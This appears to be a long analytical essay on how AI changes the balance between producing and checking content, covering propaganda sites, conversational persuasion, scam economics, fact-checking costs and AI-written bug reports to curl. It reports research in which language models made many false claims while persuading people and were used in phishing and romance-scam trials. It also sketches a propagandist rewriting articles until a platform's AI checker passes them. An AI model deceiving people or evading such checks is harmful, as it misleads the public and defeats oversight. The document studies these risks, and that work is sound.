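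A citation doesn't show that a guideline relied on a paper for its advice, or that the paper's findings were false. The number of papers is also uncertain. In *Beyond Retractions*, McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026) earlier searched the full text of papers for the network's name and ended up with only 120. The network was active mainly between 2019 and 2022, so later growth is unlikely to explain the difference. The larger study may have used a broader definition.

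The 120 papers in the smaller set appeared in 56 journals and had 312 authors from 40 countries. Other publications had cited them 7,042 times, and half of the papers had at least 41 citations each. Some of these citations may come from within the network or from people paid to cite its work.

The network did most of this before ChatGPT existed. Its papers looked normal enough to get into established journals, and each guideline committee that cited one would have had to investigate the paper's authors to discover the problem. Publishers have done little to help. By late 2025, they had formally retracted only three of the network's papers, and the rest remained in the major databases without a warning.

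## Do propagandists and scammers profit from AI?

AI has helped propagandists publish more, but there is much less evidence that it has brought them more readers or changed more minds. Scammers may have more to gain, because much of their work is talking to possible victims, which a chatbot can now do. Propagandists and scammers don't need their text to be true, but they still have to find people who will believe it.

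### Were lies ever expensive?

The main objection to applying the verification-cost argument to propaganda is that lies were already easy to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor raised it in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay in March 2023, days after someone leaked Meta's language model LLaMA and many experts predicted a wave of disinformation. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. Models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been freely available for years, yet Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They did know of many people who had misused AI to save time or make money, including cheating students and search spammers.

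Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, give the fullest version of the objection. Misinformation is already abundant and free, and most of it goes unnoticed. A small group of very active users consumes most of the rest. They seek it out because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions, and a larger supply doesn't create more people like them or give anyone more time to read. AI can also improve reliable news, which people see far more often. Simon and colleagues estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for its net effect to favor misinformation.

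The objection is that a propagandist gains little from AI, even if it saves nearly all the cost of writing. For example, an operation might spend $20,000 on writing and $80,000 on accounts, websites and advertising. If AI made the writing free, the operation could spend the whole $100,000 on distribution, only 25% more than before. At Musser's highest estimate, a 70% saving on writing, it would free only $14,000.

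Volume might still matter, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how campaigns exploit this "illusory truth effect" by posting the same message repeatedly, and suggests that AI could make such campaigns more effective. A model can reword the message each time, so the posts look less like copies. But repetition can only work on people who see more than one of the posts.

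Simon and colleagues relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies, and they acknowledged that AI might do more harm elsewhere. They also set aside the possibility of chatbots befriending people and then misleading them, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, thought personalized conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models, for both disinformation and fraud.

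### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

A well-documented case of malicious use began about six months after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. DC Weekly, part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news site with invented journalists. On September 20, 2023, it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's articles from before and after that date, using 22,889 published between April and November.

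The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used a busy earlier period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated AI's effect. They could not rule out that something else about the operation, such as its staff, had changed at the same time.

The range of topics also seems to have widened. Wack and colleagues used software to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the entropy of those shares. Entropy is zero if an article belongs entirely to one topic, and it increases as the article mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows only that individual articles mixed more topics, which is an imperfect measure of the site's range because a site could cover many topics with articles that each stick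 to one. The change in sources is more direct evidence. Before AI, the site copied mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state outlet RT. Afterwards it drew largely on Fox News and a range of Russian state media.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Reading an article made people more likely to agree with its main claim, whichever period it came from. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and people found the site equally credible in both periods.

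AI could save DC Weekly hardly any writing, because its earlier articles were copies, often with only the name of the source changed. Instead, AI gave the site more material to work with. The site could now translate Russian articles, or take a neutral report and make it hostile to Ukraine or the Democrats. In terms of the earlier formula, AI raised the share of other people's news that the site could use.

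The operators do not seem to have checked the results closely. On the first day, one article included a statement that GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News. Others included the model's notes about the slant it had been told to adopt. These mistakes helped the researchers date the switch to AI, but they didn't stop the operation. The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and within months several very similar sites had appeared under the names of other American cities.

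Wack and colleagues measured what the site published, not how many people read it. The site's known successes were a dozen or so carefully made false stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated that story, among them members of the US Congress. The thousands of rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

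### Publishing more without reaching more people

Earlier Russian operations also show that the amount an operation publishes is a poor guide to how many people it reaches. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height, around the 2016 US election. Its posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, although researchers still disagree about whether they had any effect. DC Weekly alone averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied. An article copied from RT is not comparable to an original meme, but the figures suggest that a small operation can now publish nearly as much as a large one did in 2016, though no one has shown that it can reach nearly as many people.

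Doppelganger, another Russian operation, had very little reach. CyberScoop quotes an analyst who saw at most "a handful or so of views per post" on the many accounts promoting its articles. One of its sites appeared to use AI, though the analysts could not be certain. In the same report, CyberScoop cites Microsoft as saying that AI-generated images for Chinese propaganda drew more engagement from real users.

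In October 2026, OpenAI described two operations that had used ChatGPT, according to the news site The Record. The Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators also used AI to write social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention.

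AI text did best in these cases when people or institutions with their own audiences helped spread it. An editor who accepts an article from an invented journalist gives it readers that a new account would not have. The official denials show that somebody noticed the Russian claims, but they don't show whether many people believed them. OpenAI can report only on operations it has found among its own users, so it may miss those that use open-weight models.

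AI may not benefit propagandists and their employers equally. A propagandist who is paid by the post or has to meet a daily quota gains from AI even if nobody reads the posts. The government paying for the campaign gains only if the posts reach somebody or if the savings fund something more useful.

### When chatbots pass it on

Chatbots could give propagandists a new way around the bottleneck. If a chatbot treats a propaganda site as a reliable source, it may repeat its claims to users who would never have visited the site. An article in Lawfare argues that what AI absorbs and repeats is now a greater threat than what it creates. Ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time in an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*.

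A later test was more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions that NPR wrote with NewsGuard, based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The AI summaries in some search engines warranted more caution. The two tests used different questions, so we can't tell from them how much chatbots have improved. Chatbots still make mistakes about false claims in circulation, and Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors of this kind in five months.

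Chatbots may be worse at detecting sites that look like ordinary local newspapers. In another NPR test, from October 2026, ChatGPT cited sites posing as local news in about half of its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The result suggests that a site's reach among chatbot users can depend heavily on how a few companies choose their chatbots' sources. The test didn't measure how many people ask questions that would lead to such a site, or whether they believe the answers.

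Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* investigated at least six sites that presented themselves as local news in states with important Senate races. One Nation, a political group allied with Senate Republicans, ran them. Popular Information found the network through its ads on Meta's platforms, so at least some of its readers came from paid promotion. One site's code showed that somebody had used a tool for generating dummy content to add an article dated two months before the site's address was registered. This is evidence that somebody tried to make the site look older, but not that AI wrote it. Nobody has established that AI wrote any of these sites, so the case doesn't bear directly on whether AI helps propagandists write.

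### What fact-checkers find

Fact-checkers now come across AI fakes much more often. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the charity suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. It did not present this as a rigorous count. By October 2026, AI fakes made up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checked, according to O'Leary (2026), in *What's the harm?*

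Some of these fakes do reach large audiences. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examines 112 items from January 2025 to March 2026, including videos, images, audio and false statements by chatbots. People in the UK saw them tens of millions of times. Even 20 million views would average almost 180,000 per item, though a few items may account for most of the total.

Full Fact judged that 94 of the 112 items created a substantially false or misleading impression. It also judged that 46 of the 112 had substantial potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as financial loss, damage to health or social unrest, and that the other 66 had little or none. Full Fact based these harm ratings on a model of what an item could do, not on observed harm.

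Full Fact describes its cases as a snapshot of examples that illustrate some of the possible effects, so they are not a random sample of AI fakes. Fakes that people have noticed are likely to be more popular than the rest, which means we can't use the study to estimate what proportion of all AI fakes find an audience or do harm. The results would look the same if a thousand others had gone unnoticed. The study does show that AI fakes can spread widely, which is evidence against the view that the bottleneck stops all of them.

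### Persuasion by conversation

Propagandists need to persuade people as well as get their attention, and AI may help more with persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

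The conditions shifted opinion by 9.4 points on average. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of their effect remained a month later. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Asking it to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6.

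The extra facts were less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Persuasion also increased when a model generated at least a dozen possible replies and a second model chose the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This method made a small open-weight model as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, but it reduced accuracy by about two percentage points across the open-weight models.

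Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations under these conditions contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

A propagandist can accept those false claims, but a health service that uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination would have to check 22 claims during a live conversation or restrict the chatbot to pre-approved facts. Careful users therefore have to check AI output when they use it for persuasion too, and the amount of checking rises with the number of claims that make the chatbot persuasive.

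However, persuasion rose with the number of claims the models made, by about 0.3 points per claim, and false claims were not what made them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. If the health service could remove the six or seven false claims and keep the rest, this rate suggests it would lose only about 2 of the 15.9 points. This is a rough guess, because the rate comes from comparing different instructions. The propagandist's advantage comes mostly from not having to find out which claims are false, which makes him more a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense than a liar.

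These results do not remove the bottleneck. The researchers paid participants, although they could leave after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Outside a study, few people may want to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long. For GPT-4o, the figures imply that a written message shifted opinion by about 7.2 points and a conversation by about 10.1. For conversations to match the message's total effect, a propagandist would therefore need at least about 71 people to hold one for every 100 who would have read the message.

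### Why a scammer might want to be implausible

Scammers, unlike most propagandists, need a few people to do something costly, usually send money. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explained why scammers often tell stories that most people recognize as scams. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes time, and the scammer wastes that time on anyone who becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd story puts off everyone except the most credulous, who are the most likely to pay.

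So scammers also have to spend effort checking which of the people who reply will pay, even though they don't check whether their story is true. In Herley's argument, the implausible story is a first check that takes scammers little effort, because the recipients carry it out themselves.

If AI can also conduct the conversation, the first check may no longer be worthwhile. Suppose a scammer can send one of two emails to a million people. The plausible one draws 10,000 replies, 80 of them from people who will eventually pay $2,000. The implausible one draws only 200 replies, but 40 are from people who will pay. The scammer's profit then depends on the cost of dealing with each reply:

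| Cost per reply | Profit from plausible email | Profit from implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$340,000 | $70,000 |
| $10 | $60,000 | $78,000 |
| $1 | $150,000 | $79,800 |

If staff cost $50 per reply, the scammer should use the implausible email, as Herley argued. If a chatbot does the work for $1, the plausible email earns almost twice as much as the implausible one. The two are equally profitable at about $8 per reply.

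Herley's reasoning still applies, but it may no longer lead to his conclusion. A reply costs the scammer more than the conversation itself, because a suspicious person may report the scammer to a bank, a platform or the police. If that risk adds $9 per reply, the total is $10 and the implausible email is again the better choice. AI therefore makes ordinary, skeptical people more attractive targets, but only while scammers can cheaply replace the accounts they lose.

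### Scam trials and losses

Chatbots can conduct such conversations well. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues studied romance-baiting scams, in which the scammer befriends the victim over a long period before asking for money. Interviews with 145 insiders suggested that 87% of the work is routine conversation. In a week-long trial, participants talked with both human operators and an AI agent, unaware that one of them was a machine. They trusted the AI agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The trial was small, and participants were not asked to hand over their savings, but it is evidence that chatbots can form relationships with people, which was speculation in 2023.

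AI can also make the first message more effective. Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails, which try to get the recipient to click on a harmful link, on 101 volunteers, using harmless links instead. Of those who received ordinary spam, 12% clicked. For personalized emails, the rate was 54% when human experts wrote them, 54% when AI produced them without human help, and 56% when a person checked the AI's emails and improved them where necessary.

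With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person. Any benefit from human review was too small for the trial to detect, so a scammer who sends thousands of messages has little reason to pay for it. By contrast, *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that articles by the much older model GPT-3 became more persuasive when a person edited the prompts or selected the best output. Better models may have made that work less valuable, but the results may also differ because clicking on a link is a much smaller step than changing one's mind.

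Losses to scams have grown, but it's hard to tell how much AI has contributed. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose about 43% a year, from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022. Almost all of that growth came before the release of ChatGPT, so scams, like paper mills, were expanding fast before chatbots could have helped. Losses then grew more slowly, by about 27% a year, to $16.6 billion in 2024. AI may have kept them rising when they would otherwise have leveled off, but we can't tell from these totals, which cover many kinds of internet crime and leave out the many victims who never report their losses.

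Figures from the US Federal Trade Commission fit somewhat better with the idea that scams have become more effective. The agency received about as many fraud reports in 2024 as in 2023, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%, and total losses rose by a quarter to $12.5 billion. More convincing messages and conversations would produce this pattern, but so would a shift toward investment scams, or people increasingly reporting scams only when they have lost money.

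## Who pays for skipped checks, and do better models lower the bill?

When a sender skips a check, the recipients must either do it themselves or accept the risk of a mistake. Better models reduce that risk if the sender is careless but not deceptive. But they make it easier to send more, so recipients can have more checking to do even when the average item has improved.

### How one skipped check becomes many

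Suppose the owner of a content farm publishes an article on blood thinners without checking it, which would have taken ten minutes, and 500 people read it. If 25 of them each spend ten minutes looking up the doses, that takes more than four hours in total. The other 475 rely on an article that may be wrong.

The total work of checking is smaller if one recipient can check for everyone else, as a journal editor does, or if people can ignore the item. A reader who distrusts an unfamiliar site and leaves after five seconds loses very little time. The burden is heaviest for people who have to examine whatever arrives, such as moderators, reviewers and maintainers of free software.

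Readers also tend to check less than would be best for everyone. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) explains why with an economic model. When more people check claims, everyone can more easily tell good content from bad. But readers get no reward for helping others this way, so they check only when it is worth their own time.

Zhang and Zhang also assume, but do not measure, that AI can replace people in making low-quality content but can only assist them in making high-quality content. In their model, cheaper AI therefore lowers the cost of low-quality content more, so more of it appears. Demirer and colleagues found that extra code does little to replace human effort, which supports the assumption about high-quality work, at least in software.

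### What a fact-check costs

In September 2026, the *VEX-Bench* team compared the costs of generating and checking misinformation. They used seven models to produce 5,880 articles on 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance. An AI agent then checked the articles by searching the web. These are the average costs per article, in US cents, for five of the models and for all seven together:

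| Model that wrote the article | Generation | Fact-check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| All seven | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The team took the generation cost from the data that providers returned with each article. It estimated the cost of a check by adding 2.5 cents for every web search to the price of the text the agent read and wrote.

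Checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written it, so the ratio of checking cost to writing cost varies mainly because some models write articles so cheaply. The ratio also depends on the price of web searches, which make up about two-thirds of the cost of a check. If searches were free, the average check would cost 6.4 cents, about 4.4 times as much as writing the article.

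Neither cost includes human labor. If a fact-checker who earns $30 an hour spent 20 minutes on an article, the check would cost $10, almost 700 times as much as generating it. The agent could search only public information, so it could not settle claims that required an expert or unpublished data. Many articles mixed real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with invented experts, so confirming that an institution exists isn't enough. The figures also understate the cost of producing and spreading an article, because they leave out failed attempts to generate one and the cost of finding readers.

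Checking can be affordable even when the ratio is high. The 18-cent check costs less than a hundredth of the $20 a freelancer might charge for an article, so AI has made some checking cheap too. Platforms also don't have to check every false article. One that checked only articles with at least 1,000 readers would pay less than 0.02 cents per reader.

*VEX-Bench* is more concerned with how people choose what to check. Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so they pick whatever looks specific, harmful and authoritative. AI can produce articles that look this way at almost no cost, and checking them may take time away from more important claims.

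### Used cars and careless articles

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain adverse selection, which can happen when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the cars for sale are good ones worth $10,000 and half are "lemons" worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer will pay about $7,000, the average. Owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car then keep it, which raises the share of lemons for sale and lowers the price further.

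Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, applies the idea to AI. Cao is mainly interested in work that draws on years of human learning, but the same reasoning works for careful and careless articles. It pays to inspect an item when:

ability to tell items apart × quality gap > cost of checking

The ability is 0 if inspection reveals nothing and 1 if it always gives the right answer. The quality gap is the difference in value between a good item and a bad one.

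Suppose magazines buy articles from freelancers. A careful article is worth $300 to a magazine and a careless one $60, a difference of $240. Before AI, careless articles were clumsy, and an editor could spot them with an ability of 0.9 by reading for $10 worth of time. The check was worthwhile because 0.9 × $240 is $216, more than the $10 it cost. Now careless articles read as well as careful ones, so an expert has to look up the facts to tell them apart. This costs $200 and has an ability of only 0.7. Since 0.7 × $240 is $168, less than the $200 cost, the magazines stop checking.

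They then pay every writer the average value of an article. Suppose there are 80 careful writers in four groups of 20, and the groups need at least $120, $160, $200 and $240 per article, respectively, to cover their costs. A careless article costs almost nothing to produce.

| Careful articles | Careless articles | Average value | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | $252 | 60 more careless writers join |
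| 80 | 80 | $180 | Writers who need $200 or $240 leave |
| 40 | 80 | $140 | Writers who need $160 leave |
| 20 | 80 | $108 | Writers who need $120 leave |
| 0 | 80 | $60 | No careful writers remain |

All the careful writers have left the market, even though each could have supplied an article for less than the $300 it was worth. The careless writers have not done especially well either, because the price of their articles has fallen from $252 to $60. Skipping checks can therefore do a lot of damage without making the people who skip them rich.

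Cao's condition doesn't account for how common careless articles are. If only one in five is careless, the benefit of a check after AI is 0.2 × 0.7 × $240, or about $34. Higher stakes can make checking worthwhile again. If a careless article could also cost the magazine $1,500 in legal fees, the gap would be $1,740, and the benefit of a check would be about $244, more than the $200 it costs. Cao uses the same reasoning to explain why doctors still review medical records drafted by AI and why lawyers, who risk sanctions, check their citations.

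A magazine can also avoid checking by returning to writers who have proved reliable. Careful writers are at a disadvantage only if the magazine can't recognize them.

### Job applications and peer reviews

Employers used to learn something about an applicant from a cover letter because tailoring it to the job took effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a site where clients hire people for short jobs. Employers there were willing to pay substantially more for workers who sent tailored letters before language models, but not afterwards. In a simulated market where letters give no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before AI, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

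Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site's introduction of an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access to the tool got more responses from employers. But the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer responded fell by 51%, and employers paid more attention to workers' previous jobs on the site. Checking those jobs takes less effort than reading letters closely, and it protects good workers who already have a record on the site, but not those who are new.

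Academic reviewers can also skip checks. Pangram's detector classified about 21% of nearly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. If these reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews would have a 61% chance of getting at least one. The chance that all four were AI-generated would be only 0.2%, and most papers would still have had several human reviewers.

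Human reviewers miss errors too. Cao cites a report that found invented citations in at least 50 of 300 papers submitted to the same conference. Three to five reviewers had read each of those papers without noticing.

An AI-written review can affect which papers are accepted. Latona and colleagues (2024) found in *The AI Review Lottery* that borderline papers at the 2024 conference were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if one of their reviewers had used AI. Such a review also leaves editors worse off than Akerlof's used-car buyers, who know that nobody has inspected the car, because editors may believe the reviewer has checked the paper.

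Both cases support the first part of Cao's argument, in which a signal loses its value or a check lapses, but they don't show that careful people have left. Galdin and Silbert's figures for able workers come from a simulation, and researchers who need publications can't easily stop submitting papers.

### False security reports at curl

The best test of how better models affect recipients comes from curl, a free data-transfer tool, because its maintainers have long tracked how many security reports turn out to be real. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, estimates that curl has thirty billion installations.

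In 2019, the project began paying people who reported genuine security flaws. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, or about $1,100 each. At that rate, a report with a 1% chance of being right is worth about $11 on average to the sender, who can have a chatbot write it in a minute.

The recipients needed far longer. Three or four members of the seven-person security team worked on each report, usually for at least 30 minutes each and sometimes for up to three hours. One report could take 1.5 to 12 hours of their combined time. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

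The Linux news site LWN describes an early AI-generated report that wasted a lot of Stenberg's time. It was about a function that does not exist in curl and included invented output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports revealing a real flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. Even at 1.5 hours per report, that raised the team's work for each real flaw from 9 hours to between 30 and 45.

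In May 2025, Stenberg added a question to the form for reporting flaws, asking whether the sender had used AI. Anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions, and the project would immediately ban people who sent what it judged to be AI slop. Stenberg said the project had never received a valid report made with AI's help, in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

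The new rules did not stop the false reports. By July, about 20% of the year's submissions had been AI slop, and only about 5% had revealed real vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought bans had little effect because people could open new accounts.

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to GitHub. Fewer reports arrived in the next two weeks, although Stenberg wrote in his weekly summary of February 12 that some were still slop. GitHub proved unsuitable, partly because the team couldn't publish the reports it had rejected. On March 1 the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl security moves again*.

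The reports then improved. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. Between 15% and 16% revealed real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI or slightly higher.

### Why the reports improved

Two other things changed at about the same time as the models, so the improvement might have another cause:

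| Period | Reward | Platform | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 5% confirmed |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer, some still slop |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate, 15–16% confirmed |

The platform is an unlikely explanation, because the good reports came through HackerOne, as the slop had. Moving to GitHub may have contributed to the dip in February, since some senders may not have known where to send reports.

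Ending the rewards probably drove away some people who were sending guesses in the hope of money, but their leaving can't explain why the number of real reports grew. In 2025, about 5 of every 100 reports were real. In spring 2026, the project received about 200 reports in the time it had taken to receive 100 in 2025, and about 31 of them were real.

Better models are an easier explanation for the increase. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had noticed the same trend. In April 2026, Willison quoted the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying that the change from slop to real reports had happened about a month earlier.

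This was an informal poll, and curl was not the only project to stop paying rewards. Node.js, which maintains software for running JavaScript, also stopped when the Internet Bug Bounty, the shared fund that had paid for its rewards, was paused. Still, so many projects are unlikely to have changed their rewards or platforms in the same few weeks.

In 2025, most senders were not finding real flaws with AI, but skilled people already were. In *ignore the slop* and other posts, Stenberg describes the first accurate report of this kind, which Google's Big Sleep team sent in August 2025. A month later, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath. The list led to about 50 fixes. By 2026, ordinary users seem to have been getting results that had recently required an expert with specialized tools.

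The reports have also become easier to check. Many now come with a reproducer, a short program that triggers the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. A maintainer can run it instead of following a long argument. (The maintainer does have to run it, because the early fake report also claimed to include a demonstration.)

Proposed changes to curl's code have long had this advantage. About 200 automatic jobs build and test each change, so one that breaks something often fails before a maintainer spends any time on it. A false report written in prose doesn't go through any such tests.

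### Better reports, more work

Better models reduced the time spent on reports for each vulnerability found but increased the total time. If a report takes at least 1.5 hours to assess, the 100 reports from 2025 took at least 150 hours, or 30 hours for each vulnerability. The 200 reports from 2026 took at least 300 hours, or about 10 hours for each vulnerability. The number of reports that did not reveal a vulnerability also rose, from about 95 to 169, although many more of these now pointed to an ordinary bug.

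A real flaw also creates work that a false report doesn't. Somebody has to fix it, find out when it was introduced and write a public warning. By May 2026, the project was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and earlier posts, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because it gave them time to rest and work on other parts of curl. They kept helping customers who paid for support, and he thought worried companies might sign up, but none did.

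The reports kept coming after the break. The release on October 14 fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious. Later that month, the project began asking people to report the less serious flaws in public so that outsiders could help assess them. This gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws before a fix is released, but Stenberg saw no other way for the maintainers to cope.

All this work has made curl safer. By late November, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as they had paid for between 2019 and July 2025. Most were minor, and Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI tends to find problems no user has run into. But attackers can use the same tools, so the project can't ignore reports just because AI helped write them.

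The shortage is now of people who can assess and fix flaws rather than people who can find them. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the fund had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% towards fixing them. HackerOne said AI had changed the balance between finding and fixing flaws.

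The AI-disclosure question also no longer helps in judging a report's quality. In the fall of 2026, Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

### Can AI do the checking?

Recipients could use AI to check other people's AI output, but Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on this. They expect automation to get cheaper faster than verification, which they think will remain expensive because it depends on human time and experience, which are hard to increase.

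AI might also reduce the number of people able to check. Experts learn by doing routine work early in their careers, so if AI takes over that work, fewer people will become experts. Cao makes the same point and cites a 16% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. But this fall doesn't show that any of these occupations is short of reviewers yet.

Catalini and colleagues also think that AI checks create false confidence, because models tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of its drafts, and an AI checker missed a fifth of the errors in a test. A user who relied on the test would expect 2% of drafts to go out with an error. But if half the model's errors come from false beliefs that the checker shares, the checker misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, so 6% of drafts go out with an error.

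Checking can still become cheaper despite these risks. The *VEX-Bench* agent's 18-cent check used no human time, and its price can fall as models and searches get cheaper. If the costs of generating and checking an article both fell by 90%, checking would still cost 12 times as much as generating, but a check would cost less than two cents. Many recipients could then afford to check everything they read.

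Curl's maintainers run AI reviewers on proposed code changes, and these often find another real problem or two after the human reviewers have no more comments. Stenberg says human reviews are still much better overall, because people notice different things and keep the changes consistent with the project's design.

AI checkers are less good at judging how much a problem matters. In May 2026, curl received a scan of its code by Anthropic's Mythos model, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours on them and agreed with one. In November, an Anthropic service that scans free software reported 45 vulnerabilities, with these results:

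- 5 were vulnerabilities.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was the wrong way round, and the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The scan reported 45 vulnerabilities. Something needed fixing in 41 of those cases (91%), but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl's maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as one. They still had to examine all 45 reports to find the five, and Stenberg thought the reports were far too long. People still have to make this kind of judgment outside areas such as mathematics, where a proof checker can settle the matter.

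### Careless and deceptive users after better models

Better models solve much of the problem with careless users because these models write drafts with fewer errors. The best ones now rarely invent references. In the magazine example, suppose better models raise the value of a careless article from $60 to $250. The average value then can't fall below $250, which covers every careful writer's costs, so none of them has to leave even if nobody checks. Skipping a check also does less harm, because a careless article is now worth only $50 less than a careful one.

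Cao is less optimistic, arguing that better models speed up the decline of careful work by making it harder to recognize. That concern is reasonable if we value the learning behind an article as well as the article itself. But a magazine that only wants accurate articles loses little if it cannot tell careful work from careless work once both are accurate.

Better models don't help readers in this way when users are deceptive, because those users aren't trying to be accurate. An article promoting a fake cure is just as harmful when a better model writes it, and it may be harder to recognize. If so, checking becomes less worthwhile for deceptive content, where it is most needed, because the quality gap between good and bad articles is the same but readers are less able to tell them apart.

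AI checkers can at least make deception more expensive. Suppose a platform's checker blocks 80% of false articles, and a propagandist tests each article on a similar checker and rewrites it until it passes. He would need five attempts on average. At *VEX-Bench* prices, each attempt costs about 19 cents, so an article would cost almost a dollar instead of a cent and a half. He, too, would have to pay for checks, though only to find out whether the platform will catch his article.

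## Can watermarks, labels and detectors change the balance?

A watermark or detector can show that AI helped make an item, but not whether anyone checked the result. Suppose the doctor and the content-farm owner have the same model draft their articles on blood thinners. Both drafts carry the same watermark, although she then corrects every wrong dose and he never reads his. A third person misremembers a dose while writing an article without AI, and that article has no watermark.

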